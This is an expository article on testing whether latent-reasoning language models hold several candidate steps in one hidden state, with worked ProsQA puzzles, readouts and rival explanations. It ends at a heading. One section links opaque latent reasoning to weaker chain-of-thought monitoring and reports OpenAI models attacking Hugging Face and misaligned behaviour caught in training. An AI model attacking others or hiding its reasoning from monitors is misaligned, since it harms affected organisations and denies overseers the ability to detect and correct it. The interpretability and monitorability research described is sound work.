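# Testing whether a neural representation holds several hypotheses at once or has settled on one

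## Latent reasoning and how hidden states are read

In latent reasoning, a language model passes a vector (a long list of numbers) from one intermediate step of a problem to the next and produces words only at the end. Most reasoning models instead write out their intermediate steps as text before they answer.

A written reasoning step usually names one thing, but a vector can represent several. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) presented evidence in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that a single latent step can encode several possible next steps at once, which would let a model follow several paths in parallel. Theorists have since proved that a network can work this way, but researchers have reached conflicting conclusions from experiments on whether trained networks do.

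These tests examine the hidden state, the vector that a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes its input. Hypothesis superposition means that one hidden state encodes several candidate steps or answers for the same problem, and collapse means that only one of them remains.

### A problem with a fork in it

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) illustrates the question with a small logic puzzle. Rex is a dax. Every dax is both a wug and a zug. Every wug is a blicket. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?

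```
Rex → dax → wug → blicket
         ↘
           zug
```

The answer, called the target, is blicket. Rex links only to dax, but dax links to both wug and zug. Wug is the correct next node because it leads to blicket, while zug is a wrong neighbour because it is a dead end. These labels depend on how far the reasoning has got. At dax, blicket is only the target, but once the path reaches wug, blicket is also the correct next node. Finding "blicket" in a hidden state therefore means something different at these two steps.

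The puzzle is a small version of those in ProsQA, a synthetic dataset that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. ProsQA problems have on average 23 nodes, 36 links and a shortest path of 3.8 links. The construction algorithm adds nodes one at a time and tends to attach them to deep nodes, which makes the chains longer. It also balances the number of nodes descending from the starting entity with the number descending from the root of the false option, to make it harder to guess the answer from the graph's shape.

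The bigger graphs are also messier. In one published problem, Tom is a terpus, and the question is whether he is a lempus or a scrompus. Terpus links to brimpus, gerpus, fompus and lorpus. Brimpus links directly to lempus, and gerpus reaches it by a detour through brimpus. Fompus and lorpus are wrong neighbours. Anyone who scores candidates on this problem has to check where each neighbour leads before calling it wrong.

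### From words to probabilities

A language model works on pieces of text called tokens. Common words are often one token, while an invented word like "lempus" may take several. The network looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. In the small version of GPT-2, the 2019 model used in many latent-reasoning experiments, a hidden state has 768 numbers.

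After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by an output matrix $W$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $s_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a model has a vocabulary of only three words and, at the fork, gives wug a score of 2, zug 2 and blicket 0, softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If the score of wug rises to 5, its probability rises to about 0.95, while zug falls to about 0.05 and blicket to less than 0.01.

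Entropy puts a number on the difference in spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ options share it equally. With natural logarithms, the first case above has an entropy of 0.89, the second 0.23, and the maximum for three words is 1.10. Entropy doesn't depend on what the options are, so an even split between "wug" and "zug" has the same entropy as an even split between "of" and "in". This causes problems in practice. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at high-entropy predictions in a large model, they found uncertainty over prepositions and punctuation, but no sign of a choice between key entities.

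### What goes back into the network

In written chain-of-thought reasoning, the model selects one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Repeating this allows a longer calculation than a single pass through the layers. At the fork, the text has to continue with either "wug" or "zug", and the new input represents only that word. The other option can still affect the computation, because later positions can use hidden states from earlier ones.

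Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, skips the selection. After the question, a special marker switches the model into latent mode. The network processes the sequence and produces its last hidden state, which a final normalisation step keeps to a moderate size. Coconut places this vector directly into the next input slot, where an embedding would otherwise go, and runs the network again. If the marker stands at position $i$, the input sequence becomes

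$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\ h_i,\ h_{i+1},\ h_{i+2}, \dots$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and each $h$ is a latent step. After a fixed number of latent steps, six in the case of ProsQA, a second marker switches the model back to words.

A pretrained model has to learn to use these vectors, and Coconut teaches it in stages. Training begins with fully written solutions. For Rex, the written steps would be that Rex is a dax, that a dax is a wug and that a wug is a blicket. The first stage replaces the first written step with a latent one, the next stage replaces the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. GPT-2 reached 97.0% on ProsQA with this staging and 76.1% without it, which is no better than a model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer with no reasoning steps.

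At every stage, the training objective scores only the text that comes after the latent steps. It doesn't require the first vector to mean "Rex is a dax", and any vector that helps predict that text will do. So what a latent step contains is an open question even for the people who trained the model.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also feeds the last hidden state back into the model, but trains the model differently. Each hidden state first passes through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step. During training, the same model acts as a teacher, which learns from written reasoning, and as a student, which takes six latent steps and then answers. The training objective penalises the difference between the student's and teacher's hidden states, across all layers, at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). Shen and colleagues removed the last written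 step from the teacher's solutions because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it, and its hidden state would then contain little information about the reasoning. With GPT-2 as the base, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. Here too, the objective does not specify what an individual latent step should contain.

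Soft Thinking needs no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, applied it to existing reasoning models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, but instead of selecting a token, the method averages the token embeddings, weighting each by its probability:

$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

If wug has a probability of 0.6 and zug 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of wug plus 0.4 times the embedding of zug. In practice, the method first discards improbable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. The latent phase ends when the most probable token is the one that closes the reasoning, or when entropy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps.

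Small models such as GPT-2 use one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores. Larger models usually have two separate matrices, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a raw hidden state is then a poor input, even after heavy retraining. They use a probability-weighted average of embeddings instead because it is closer to what the network normally receives. They concede that this average is still unlike anything in the training data and can make the output degenerate into repetition.

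Soft Thinking puts a known mixture into the input, so a test for hypothesis superposition needs to check whether the layers above preserve it. With the two trained methods, Coconut and CODI, the test must first establish whether there is a mixture at all.

### Why it matters what a latent step contains

Written reasoning gives overseers an incomplete but useful record of what a model computes. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that OpenAI has caught misaligned behaviour in a model under training by monitoring its chain of thought. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

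In latent reasoning, a model's intermediate steps are vectors instead of text, so researchers must interpret them with readouts, which are procedures that turn a hidden state into scores for candidates. If a vector holds three candidate plans and the readout reports only one, a monitor would miss the other two. A readout that lists candidates with no influence on the answer would instead cause many false alarms.

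By September 2026, no developer had publicly described a deployed frontier model that replaces its written reasoning with latent steps as Coconut does. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Just before its release on September 3, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* disclosed a design feature that lets the model reveal less of its reasoning. The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs some of the network's layers repeatedly before the model produces a token. This adds unwritten computation to each token, but the model still writes a chain of thought. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers told critics they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, put Astra's depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

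OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't tie this to the architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes it to other trends, including that models have become much more capable without any written reasoning. He sees promise in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Outsiders cannot yet check how much of the decline in monitorability comes from the loops. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish externally verified figures for "opaque serial depth", a proxy for how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing any of it down.

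### Reading a hidden state

The cheapest readout is the logit lens. It takes a hidden state from any layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it had come from the last one, applying the model's own output matrix and softmax:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(\ell)})$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and no training is needed. The same calculation works on a latent step, even though the model never performs it there. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) calls it vocabulary projection. At the Rex fork, one would look only at the probabilities of wug, zug and blicket. The lens detects only what the output matrix is sensitive to, so it can miss zug if the network stores it in some other form for later layers to use.

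A probe can find information in such forms. It is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, that researchers train to predict some property. They collect hidden states from many puzzles, label each one (say, by whether a given node is a neighbour of the current node), fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. However, the added sensitivity can make the results misleading. The question about Rex states that every dax is a zug, and a hidden state may retain that sentence. A probe could then recover zug with high accuracy from a model that never represented zug as a possible next step.

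Hypothesis superposition is easily confused with another use of the word "superposition" in this field. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues used the word for the way a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Such a network gives each feature its own direction in the vector space and lets the directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. This describes how a network stores everything it represents, across all inputs, whereas hypothesis superposition concerns the candidates represented at the same time for a single problem. A network can have the first without the second, and the overlap can even look like hypothesis superposition. If the directions for wug and zug are not quite perpendicular, a hidden state that encodes only wug will still give zug a score above zero.

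## What the claim of several simultaneous hypotheses means, and what could imitate it

A high readout score for both wug and zug at the Rex fork is consistent with several claims about the model, some much stronger than others. The weakest is decodability, the claim that a readout can recover both names from the model's hidden states. Co-presence is the claim that a single state contains both names on a single problem. Use is the claim that later computation depends on both, so that deleting zug from the state would change what the model does next. The strongest is parallel development, the claim that the model works out the consequences of wug and zug at the same time.

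The puzzle can't yet test parallel development, because nothing follows from zug. Adding the sentence "every zug is a plim" fixes this. A model that develops both branches should then go from a state containing wug and zug to one containing blicket and plim.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes similar distinctions for language models that choose between paths. Sion separates information about possible futures, the computation that builds this information, and its causal influence on the choice, and argues that each needs its own evidence.

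### The definition under test

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say a model reasons in superposition at a particular layer and position if its hidden state there "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". This definition requires decodability and co-presence, because a single state has to hold the whole distribution. It doesn't require use or parallel development, although the word "reasons" suggests both. They also distinguish forced superposition, where the method builds the mixture into the input (as Soft Thinking does), from learned superposition, which emerges in training. This distinction is about the mixture's origin and doesn't specify what the model does with it.

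Taken literally, the definition is too broad because it counts uncertainty over punctuation, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues themselves distinguish from exploring different reasoning paths. But the phrase "in token space" also excludes candidates that the logit lens would miss.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the state must hold competing incorrect candidates at the same time. In the problem about Tom the terpus, brimpus and gerpus both lead to lempus, so a state that holds only these two contains no wrong alternative. To count, it would also need to hold fompus or lorpus. When Aswal and colleagues added up the probability of all nodes at a given depth in the graph, the total closely followed the probability of the nodes that lead to the answer, so what looked like a broad search frontier was mostly weight on correct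 nodes.

The claim to test is that, on a single problem, the hidden state at one layer and position encodes at least two competing next steps, at least one of them wrong. It is a further claim that the model uses these steps, and another that it develops them in parallel.

### The claim at full strength

Parallel development is possible in principle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, specified the weights of a two-layer transformer in which every latent step is an even sum of the embeddings of all nodes reached so far:

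$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} e(v)$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start, and $|V_c|$ is the number of nodes in it. If the start is Rex, $t_0$ is the embedding of Rex. Two steps later, the state is half the sum of the embeddings of Rex, dax, wug and zug.

Each link in the prompt ends with a marker token, and the network's first layer copies the names of the link's two nodes into that marker. In the second layer, the latent step attends to every link whose starting node it already contains, and adds the node at the other end. In the same pass, it adds blicket through the link from wug and plim through the link from zug. A last component then drops nodes with very little weight and makes the remaining weights equal. After the last latent step, the model outputs whichever of the question's two options, blicket or gorple, has more weight in the final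 state. The number of steps is at most the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between two of its nodes. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the best known result needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems and measured how strongly each latent step attended to different links. At the second step, links from reachable nodes had an average score of 0.71 and links from unreachable ones 0.03, roughly as the construction predicts. The weights were very uneven, though. At the fourth step, links on the path to the answer scored 2.23, compared with an average of 0.61 (standard deviation 0.95) for the whole search frontier. These figures are averages over the test set, so they fit both a model that follows several branches on each problem and one that follows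 a single branch on most problems.

### Why a spread-out output proves little

Training teaches a language model to output a distribution. Suppose that a model cannot yet tell which branch leads to the target, and that in puzzles of this kind the written solution takes the first-named branch 60% of the time. If the model gives that branch probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p),$$

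which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The best output is a 60/40 split, and a model can learn to produce it without following either branch.

Zhu and colleagues trained a variant of Coconut to predict, at each training stage, a node drawn at random from the current search frontier, instead of the next node on the correct path as in ordinary Coconut training. Loss is then lowest when the model gives every frontier node equal probability, so a spread-out prediction follows directly from the training target. The ordinary version is more interesting because the model still gives weight to other frontier nodes even though its training data contains only correct paths.

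Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. They track a number that measures how strongly a latent step attends to links that start from nodes it contains. During training this number rises and then levels off. If it kept growing, nodes with several incoming links would collect nearly all the weight, and the model could discard the right branch for no good reason. Because it stays bounded, several neighbours keep comparable weights. Such a model needs only local search, the ability to find which nodes are one link away, and doesn't have to plan the whole route. The analysis assumes that the earlier latent steps already contain an even sum of nodes, so it shows how training could produce superposition but not whether it did so in GPT-2. A model that keeps both branches because it cannot yet choose between them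 has the same output as a model that is merely unsure, and the two differ only in what happens at the next step.

The original evidence for Coconut has this problem too. Hao and colleagues switched the model back to words after a latent step and scored each candidate node by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name. They interpret the scores as an implicit value function, an estimate of how likely each node is to lead to the answer. After the first latent step, the combined score of the top three candidates was clearly higher than that of the top two, which was clearly higher than that of the top one. These gaps were smaller after the second step. Hao and colleagues read this as parallel exploration that gradually narrows, but a model whose uncertainty fell between the two steps would produce the same numbers.

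Models that reason in words also encode odds of this kind. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that hidden states partway through a written chain of thought contain a rich signal about how probable different later behaviours are. A model can encode a 60% chance of one behaviour and a 40% chance of another without having pursued both.

### Seven explanations that compete with superposition

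Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that even a statistically significant result cannot decide between hypotheses that predict the same thing. Superposition and at least seven other explanations all predict a high score for zug, so a test is useful only where the other explanations' predictions differ from those of superposition.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the hidden state retains the name zug, or the sentence linking it to dax, from the prompt. A name that appears in the prompt equally often but isn't linked to dax gives a baseline for the name alone. Ruling out a retained sentence requires a matched control, which is a comparison model that lacks the proposed mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible.

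A model may also have already settled on wug, with zug as the runner-up. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and found that the model tends to fix its top tokens in order. The first choice stops changing at some layer, the second at a later layer, and so on. The runner-up can be informative. When the first choice was wrong, the second was much more often right if its rank had settled than if it hadn't. But a clear runner-up in the last layers can appear after the model has made its choice, and may not affect the next step.

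Averaging over problems can make the state seem to hold several hypotheses at once when it holds only one on each problem. If it holds only wug on half the problems and only zug on the other half, the mean score is the same as if it held both on every problem.

Alternating between hypotheses can also look like holding several at once. Sion describes a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish, who recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. The position they decoded ran ahead of the animal, sometimes down one route and then down the other. A readout pooled over the whole pause would have found both routes together. A latent reasoning model could likewise represent wug at one latent step and zug at the next. Later steps can attend to both, so the model as a whole would have two candidates available, but no single state would contain both.

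In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues decoded the candidates at each of six latent steps in a Coconut model trained on ProsQA. Nodes near the start gained support first and soon lost it, then deeper nodes gained support, and finally the answers did. Partway through this progression, Chen and colleagues interrupted the model once, wrote out its top candidate as a token, and let the latent steps continue. This markedly delayed progress towards the right answer, whereas a random change of similar size to the state did little harm. If each state had contained only its top candidate, writing it out should have done little harm too. The result suggests that the state held more than that, though not necessarily rival candidates. However, Coconut training never places a written token between two latent steps, so the unfamiliar format could have contributed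 to the delay, and the random change doesn't control for this.

A probe can also infer a hypothesis that the state doesn't encode. If it learns to detect that the state encodes wug and that the fork offers wug and zug, it can output zug by elimination. Sion ran into this problem when trying to decode the path that a language model had not chosen. In a follow-up, Sion built pairs of puzzles in which the correct answer for the rejected path changed, while the chosen action, the candidate labels and the model's vectors for those candidates stayed the same. A decoder that uses only these unchanged inputs cannot be right more than half the time. The probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better. Sion treats this as a limit on what the probe found, not as evidence that the model lacked the information.

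Similar names can also make a representation appear to hold several hypotheses at once. The invented words in ProsQA mostly end in "-pus", and a readout that responds to this shared ending will raise the scores of lempus, grimpus and rorpus together. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by giving each node its own token. In ordinary text, related meanings can have the same effect, since words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

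Finally, the hidden state may encode only that the matter is undecided. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used words for doubt and certainty to find directions in the hidden state for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. When they pushed the state along these directions, models gave hesitant and less confident answers even to simple questions. None of the directions represents a specific candidate answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes single neurons that adjust the spread of the whole output distribution. Suppressing one of them in GPT-2 small reduced entropy by up to 70% on repeated text. Another type shifts the output towards overall word frequencies, which makes common words more probable whether or not they are plausible answers.

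A signal that means only "undecided" can still make wug and zug readable, because later layers can look up the available names in the prompt. One way to test whether the state contains the names themselves is to copy it into a run on a puzzle with the same structure but different names. If the state contains only "undecided", the model should be unsure between the new names. If it contains wug and zug, their scores should rise even though the new puzzle never mentions them.

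| Rival explanation | What it predicts at the fork | Test that separates it from superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the prompt | Zug is readable whether or not the model treats it as a possible next step | Compare zug with an equally frequent name that dax doesn't link to, and run a matched control |
| Early commitment with a leftover | Wug's lead is fixed before zug's rank settles, and zug has no later effect | Weaken or replace zug in the state and look for changes in later steps |
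| Average over collapsed problems | Each problem shows one name, but which name varies | Examine the scores problem by problem |
| Alternation | Each state shows one name, which changes between steps or positions | Read both candidates from the same layer, position and run |
| Inference by the probe | Zug is readable only when other information gives it away | Change the rejected branch and keep the choice and candidate names fixed |
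| Similar words | Unreachable names that resemble wug score as high as zug | Reassign the names at random and give each its own token |
| An undecided signal | The state is the same whichever names are at the fork | Copy the state into a puzzle with different names |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, a state may contain both a trace of the prompt and an undecided signal. So even if a model passes one test, the others are still needed.

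### What a single vector cannot settle

If a readout passes all the relevant checks and finds both wug and zug in one state, on one problem, that is good evidence that both are present at once. It does not show whether the network uses them or develops them in parallel, and neither would a more accurate readout of the same vector.

Suppose two networks produce exactly the same state $h$, the sum of a wug component and a zug component. In the first network, the later layers respond to both components. In the second, the later layers' weights cancel the zug component, so it never affects anything. A readout depends only on $h$, not on the weights that act on it, so it must give the same result for both networks even though only the first uses the zug component.

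A vector that contains both wug and zug can also be read in two ways. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, it means that both nodes are reachable. Under Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' definition, it means that the next step is one or the other. Which reading is right depends on whether later layers follow both links or select one.

A model can also end up with an even mixture because it has lost information. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, proved that, under some conditions, repeatedly feeding a mixture back into a model makes a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split drift towards the same 50/50 state. A readout would still find both candidates, but the state would no longer show which one originally had more weight. In the pretrained models Backour measured, a small lead more often grew until one candidate had nearly all the weight.

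A sequence of readouts, such as zug at one latent step and plim at the next, shows which candidates appear and when, but not whether one state produced the next. The question remains in the model's context, and each latent step can attend to it again. Hao and colleagues have a result of this type. After the first latent step, the model gave its highest score, 0.33, to lempus. After the second, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is a child of grimpus. They conclude that the model had kept grimpus available while it favoured lempus. But the second step could have found the route through grimpus from the prompt, even if the first had dropped grimpus completely.

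A readout that finds only wug is also inconclusive, because it may have missed zug. To show that the model uses the candidates or develops them in parallel, researchers have to change one candidate in the state and observe what happens to the rest of the computation. Aswal and colleagues caution that this change may push the model into states it would never normally reach, and that more than one mechanism may explain the effect.

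## Models in which the right verdict is known

If a readout finds only wug at the Rex fork, either the model has dropped zug or the readout has missed it. Researchers can judge which is more likely by running the same readout on a network known to hold both names. If it misses zug there too, its failure to find a name in other networks is little evidence that the name is absent. Researchers also need a network known to hold only one name. If the readout finds two names there, they can't trust it when it finds two names in another network.

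Researchers can be certain of a network's states if they set its weights by hand. Otherwise, they can train a network on a task for which they can calculate what its hidden states should contain. This gives them a precise prediction to check, although the trained network may not match it.

### A network with weights set by hand

Zhu and colleagues set the weights of their two-layer transformer by hand, so its latent steps are known exactly. With the extra sentence "every zug is a plim", the Rex puzzle has seven nodes. The construction gives each node an embedding of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others, so a list of weights describes any state completely:

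| State | Rex | dax | wug | zug | blicket | plim | gorple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_3$ | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

The weights shrink because the network rescales every state to length 1, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

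To get from $t_1$ to $t_2$, the network uses copies of each link's two nodes, which two attention heads in the first layer have written into the link's marker token. Each head copies one node into its own part of the marker's vector, called a buffer. The marker for "every dax is a wug" holds dax in its first buffer and wug in its second. On other tokens, these heads attend to the start of the prompt, where there is nothing useful to copy.

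In the second layer, a single head takes the inner product of the latent step with the first buffer of each marker. An inner product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and it is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. A link therefore scores zero unless the state contains its starting node. At $t_1$ three links match: Rex to dax, dax to wug and dax to zug. Softmax gives each of them almost a third of the attention, and the head adds their end nodes to the state with a weight of about 0.19 each:

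$$0.71\,\text{Rex} + 0.90\,\text{dax} + 0.19\,\text{wug} + 0.19\,\text{zug}$$

Slight traces of the other nodes also remain, because softmax never gives a link exactly zero attention. A small feed-forward network removes them by setting every weight above a threshold to 1 and every other weight to 0. For a graph with $n$ nodes the threshold is $1/(4n)$, or 0.036 here, so Rex, dax, wug and zug all pass. Rescaling then gives each a weight of 0.5, which is $t_2$. On the next pass five links match, blicket and plim enter with a weight of about 0.12, and the same two steps give all six nodes a weight of 0.41.

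To answer, the network adds the question's two options, blicket and gorple, to the last state in equal amounts. Only blicket was already in that state, so it ends up with twice gorple's weight (0.60 against 0.30).

This network is useful for calibration because it exposes mistakes that would go unnoticed elsewhere. The state $t_1$ contains two names, but Rex and dax are consecutive nodes on one path, so a test that only counts names would wrongly call it hypothesis superposition. Competing candidates first appear in $t_2$, where the logit lens gives wug and zug a score of 0.5 and gorple a score of 0. If the vocabulary has 50 tokens, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 3.1% and 1.9%. A researcher looking only for large probabilities would see an almost flat distribution, even though the raw scores separate the nodes perfectly.

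An intervention can mislead in a similar way. If researchers delete zug from $t_2$, plim is missing from $t_3$. But dax is still in the state and restores zug, so plim appears one step later. Anyone who checked only the final state of a longer run would conclude that zug had no effect.

### What the theorem establishes

Zhu and colleagues proved that one fixed set of weights works for every directed graph up to a chosen maximum size, provided that exactly one of the two options is reachable. The number of dimensions in the network's vectors has to grow in proportion to the vocabulary, since every node needs a direction perpendicular to all the others.

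In a graph with $n$ nodes, the diameter $D$ is always smaller than $n$, so $D$ latent steps are fewer than the on the order of $n^2$ written steps in the best known result. However, both figures are upper limits, and nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps. Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Written reasoning also has strengths. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) points out that choosing words at random allows approximate counting and sampling.

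Decodability, co-presence, use and parallel development all hold in this network by construction, which matters more for testing than its speed advantage. A method that fails to detect any one of them here is faulty. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce these weights.

### What the trained network holds

The two-layer network that Zhu and colleagues trained on ProsQA solved nearly all of the test problems, which take three or four links to solve. Networks of the same size trained with written reasoning or with no reasoning solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer network with written reasoning solved 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

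Zhu and colleagues then took the inner product of each latent step with each node's embedding. They called a node reachable at step $i$ if it lies within $i$ links of the start, frontier if it lies exactly $i$ links away, and optimal if it is a frontier node on the path to the answer. They ran the experiment with three random seeds, and the results agreed closely. The averages over the three runs are:

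| Nodes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

Reachable nodes score higher than unreachable ones at every step, as the construction predicts, but the weights are far from equal. The construction keeps every node in the state once the search has reached it, whereas in the trained network the average score for reachable nodes falls steadily, which suggests that older nodes fade as the frontier moves outwards.

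The groups are also nested, so the frontier average includes the optimal nodes, which makes it hard to see how much weight the wrong candidates have. If one frontier node in four were optimal, the other three would average about 4.7 at the first step, 1.8 at the second, 0.7 at the third and −0.1 at the fourth. The wrong candidates would then be clearly present early on, but by the fourth step they would score no better than unreachable nodes. The real proportion will differ from one in four, so studies should report wrong frontier nodes separately.

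Zhu and colleagues also trained a variant to predict random frontier nodes. It too reached near-perfect accuracy, and its inner products were similar, so the pattern doesn't depend on showing the network only correct paths.

The blog post *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning* examined the trained network on individual graphs instead of averages. The network's search did spread outwards from the start node, but one unreachable node also had a noticeable score, possibly because several node embeddings overlapped instead of being perpendicular. Adding an unreachable node's embedding to the state made the network explore the nodes beyond it, though the effect varied a lot between graphs. The network also failed on graphs with more branches. These were synthetic graphs unlike the training data, which may account for some of the irregularities. Still, the trained network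 evidently follows the construction only approximately.

### Why training leaves several branches in place

In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues call the strength of a latent step's attention to links from its own nodes the index-matching logit, $\mu$. Their simplified model leaves the softmax out of attention and uses symmetry between nodes to reduce the second layer's attention weights to $\mu$ alone. If $\lambda_v$ is the weight of node $v$ in the current state (zero if it is absent), one pass changes it to

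$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u ,$$

where the sum runs over all nodes $u$ that link to $v$. A node with two incoming links from the state thus gains twice as much as a node with one.

This matters if, for example, the Rex puzzle also includes the sentence "every wug is a plim". At $t_2$, the state then has two links into plim, from wug and zug, but only one into blicket, the right answer. Before softmax, plim's new weight is $\mu$ and blicket's is $0.5\mu$. After softmax, plim is $e^{0.5\mu}$ times as probable as blicket. That is about 1.6 times if $\mu$ is 1 and about 150 times if $\mu$ is 10, which nearly eliminates the right answer.

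Zhu and colleagues showed that ordinary Coconut training changes $\mu$ at a rate proportional to

$$d_\star - F(\mu).$$

Here $d_\star$ is the number of links from the state to the correct next node, and $F(\mu)$ is the average number of links from the state to each node, weighted by the probabilities the model currently predicts. In the example $d_\star$ is 1. At first $F$ is about 0.8, so $\mu$ grows, which makes plim more probable and raises $F$. Growth stops when $F$ reaches 1, at a $\mu$ of about 0.97. At that point plim is only 1.6 times as probable as blicket, and both remain in the state.

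Whether $\mu$ stays bounded depends on the graph. If no node has more incoming links than the correct one, $\mu$ grows without limit. It also grows without limit under a training objective that rewards the total probability of all reached nodes, because that total does not depend on how the probability is divided among them. Training on single correct paths therefore preserves the other branches better than this objective does.

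A real two-layer network behaved much as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues used the gap between the attention scores of frontier links and other links as a proxy for $\mu$. During the first training stage, the gap rose to about 60 and levelled off after roughly 125 passes through the data. Under a variant of the other objective, it kept rising. In the second stage, the network had trained with at most two latent steps, but it already showed the same preference for frontier links at the third and fourth steps. This suggests that it had learned a general rule for moving one link outwards rather than a separate rule for each depth. Its final accuracy was 96.2%.

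### Training the mixture directly

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoT2, a method in which each latent step is a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking. The training data gives the correct weights and CoT2 trains the model to match them, whereas Coconut never specifies what a latent step should contain.

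One task used by Gozeten and colleagues is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For the list 2, 1, 4, the answer is 1, from −2 − 1 + 4. After the first number, the possible running totals are 2 and −2, and the target is the average of their embeddings. After the second number, the possible totals are 3, 1, −1 and −3, each weighted by one quarter. The final target is the single answer. Gozeten and colleagues also constructed a one-layer transformer that solves the task by storing each running total in its own pair of sine and cosine values, so that the totals don't overlap.

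The budget, the number of sign sequences that go into the target, is adjustable. With a budget of 1, the target is always a single embedding, which amounts to ordinary written reasoning and provides the negative case a test needs. Researchers can train two networks with the same architecture on the same problems, one to hold many running totals and the other to hold one, and check whether a readout distinguishes them.

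The experiments also show that a vector can be too small for the mixture. With lists of four numbers there are 16 sequences of signs. The accuracy for each budget was:

| Numbers per vector | Budget 1 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5% | 64.2% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 24 | 70.4% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

With 16 numbers per vector, training on all 16 sequences was no better than training on one. Vectors of 32 numbers were large enough for every budget above 1 to reach about 99%. If a readout fails to recover all the candidates from the smaller vectors, the cause could be the network rather than the readout, so calibration should use a network that also performs the task well.

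### Networks that track a hidden state

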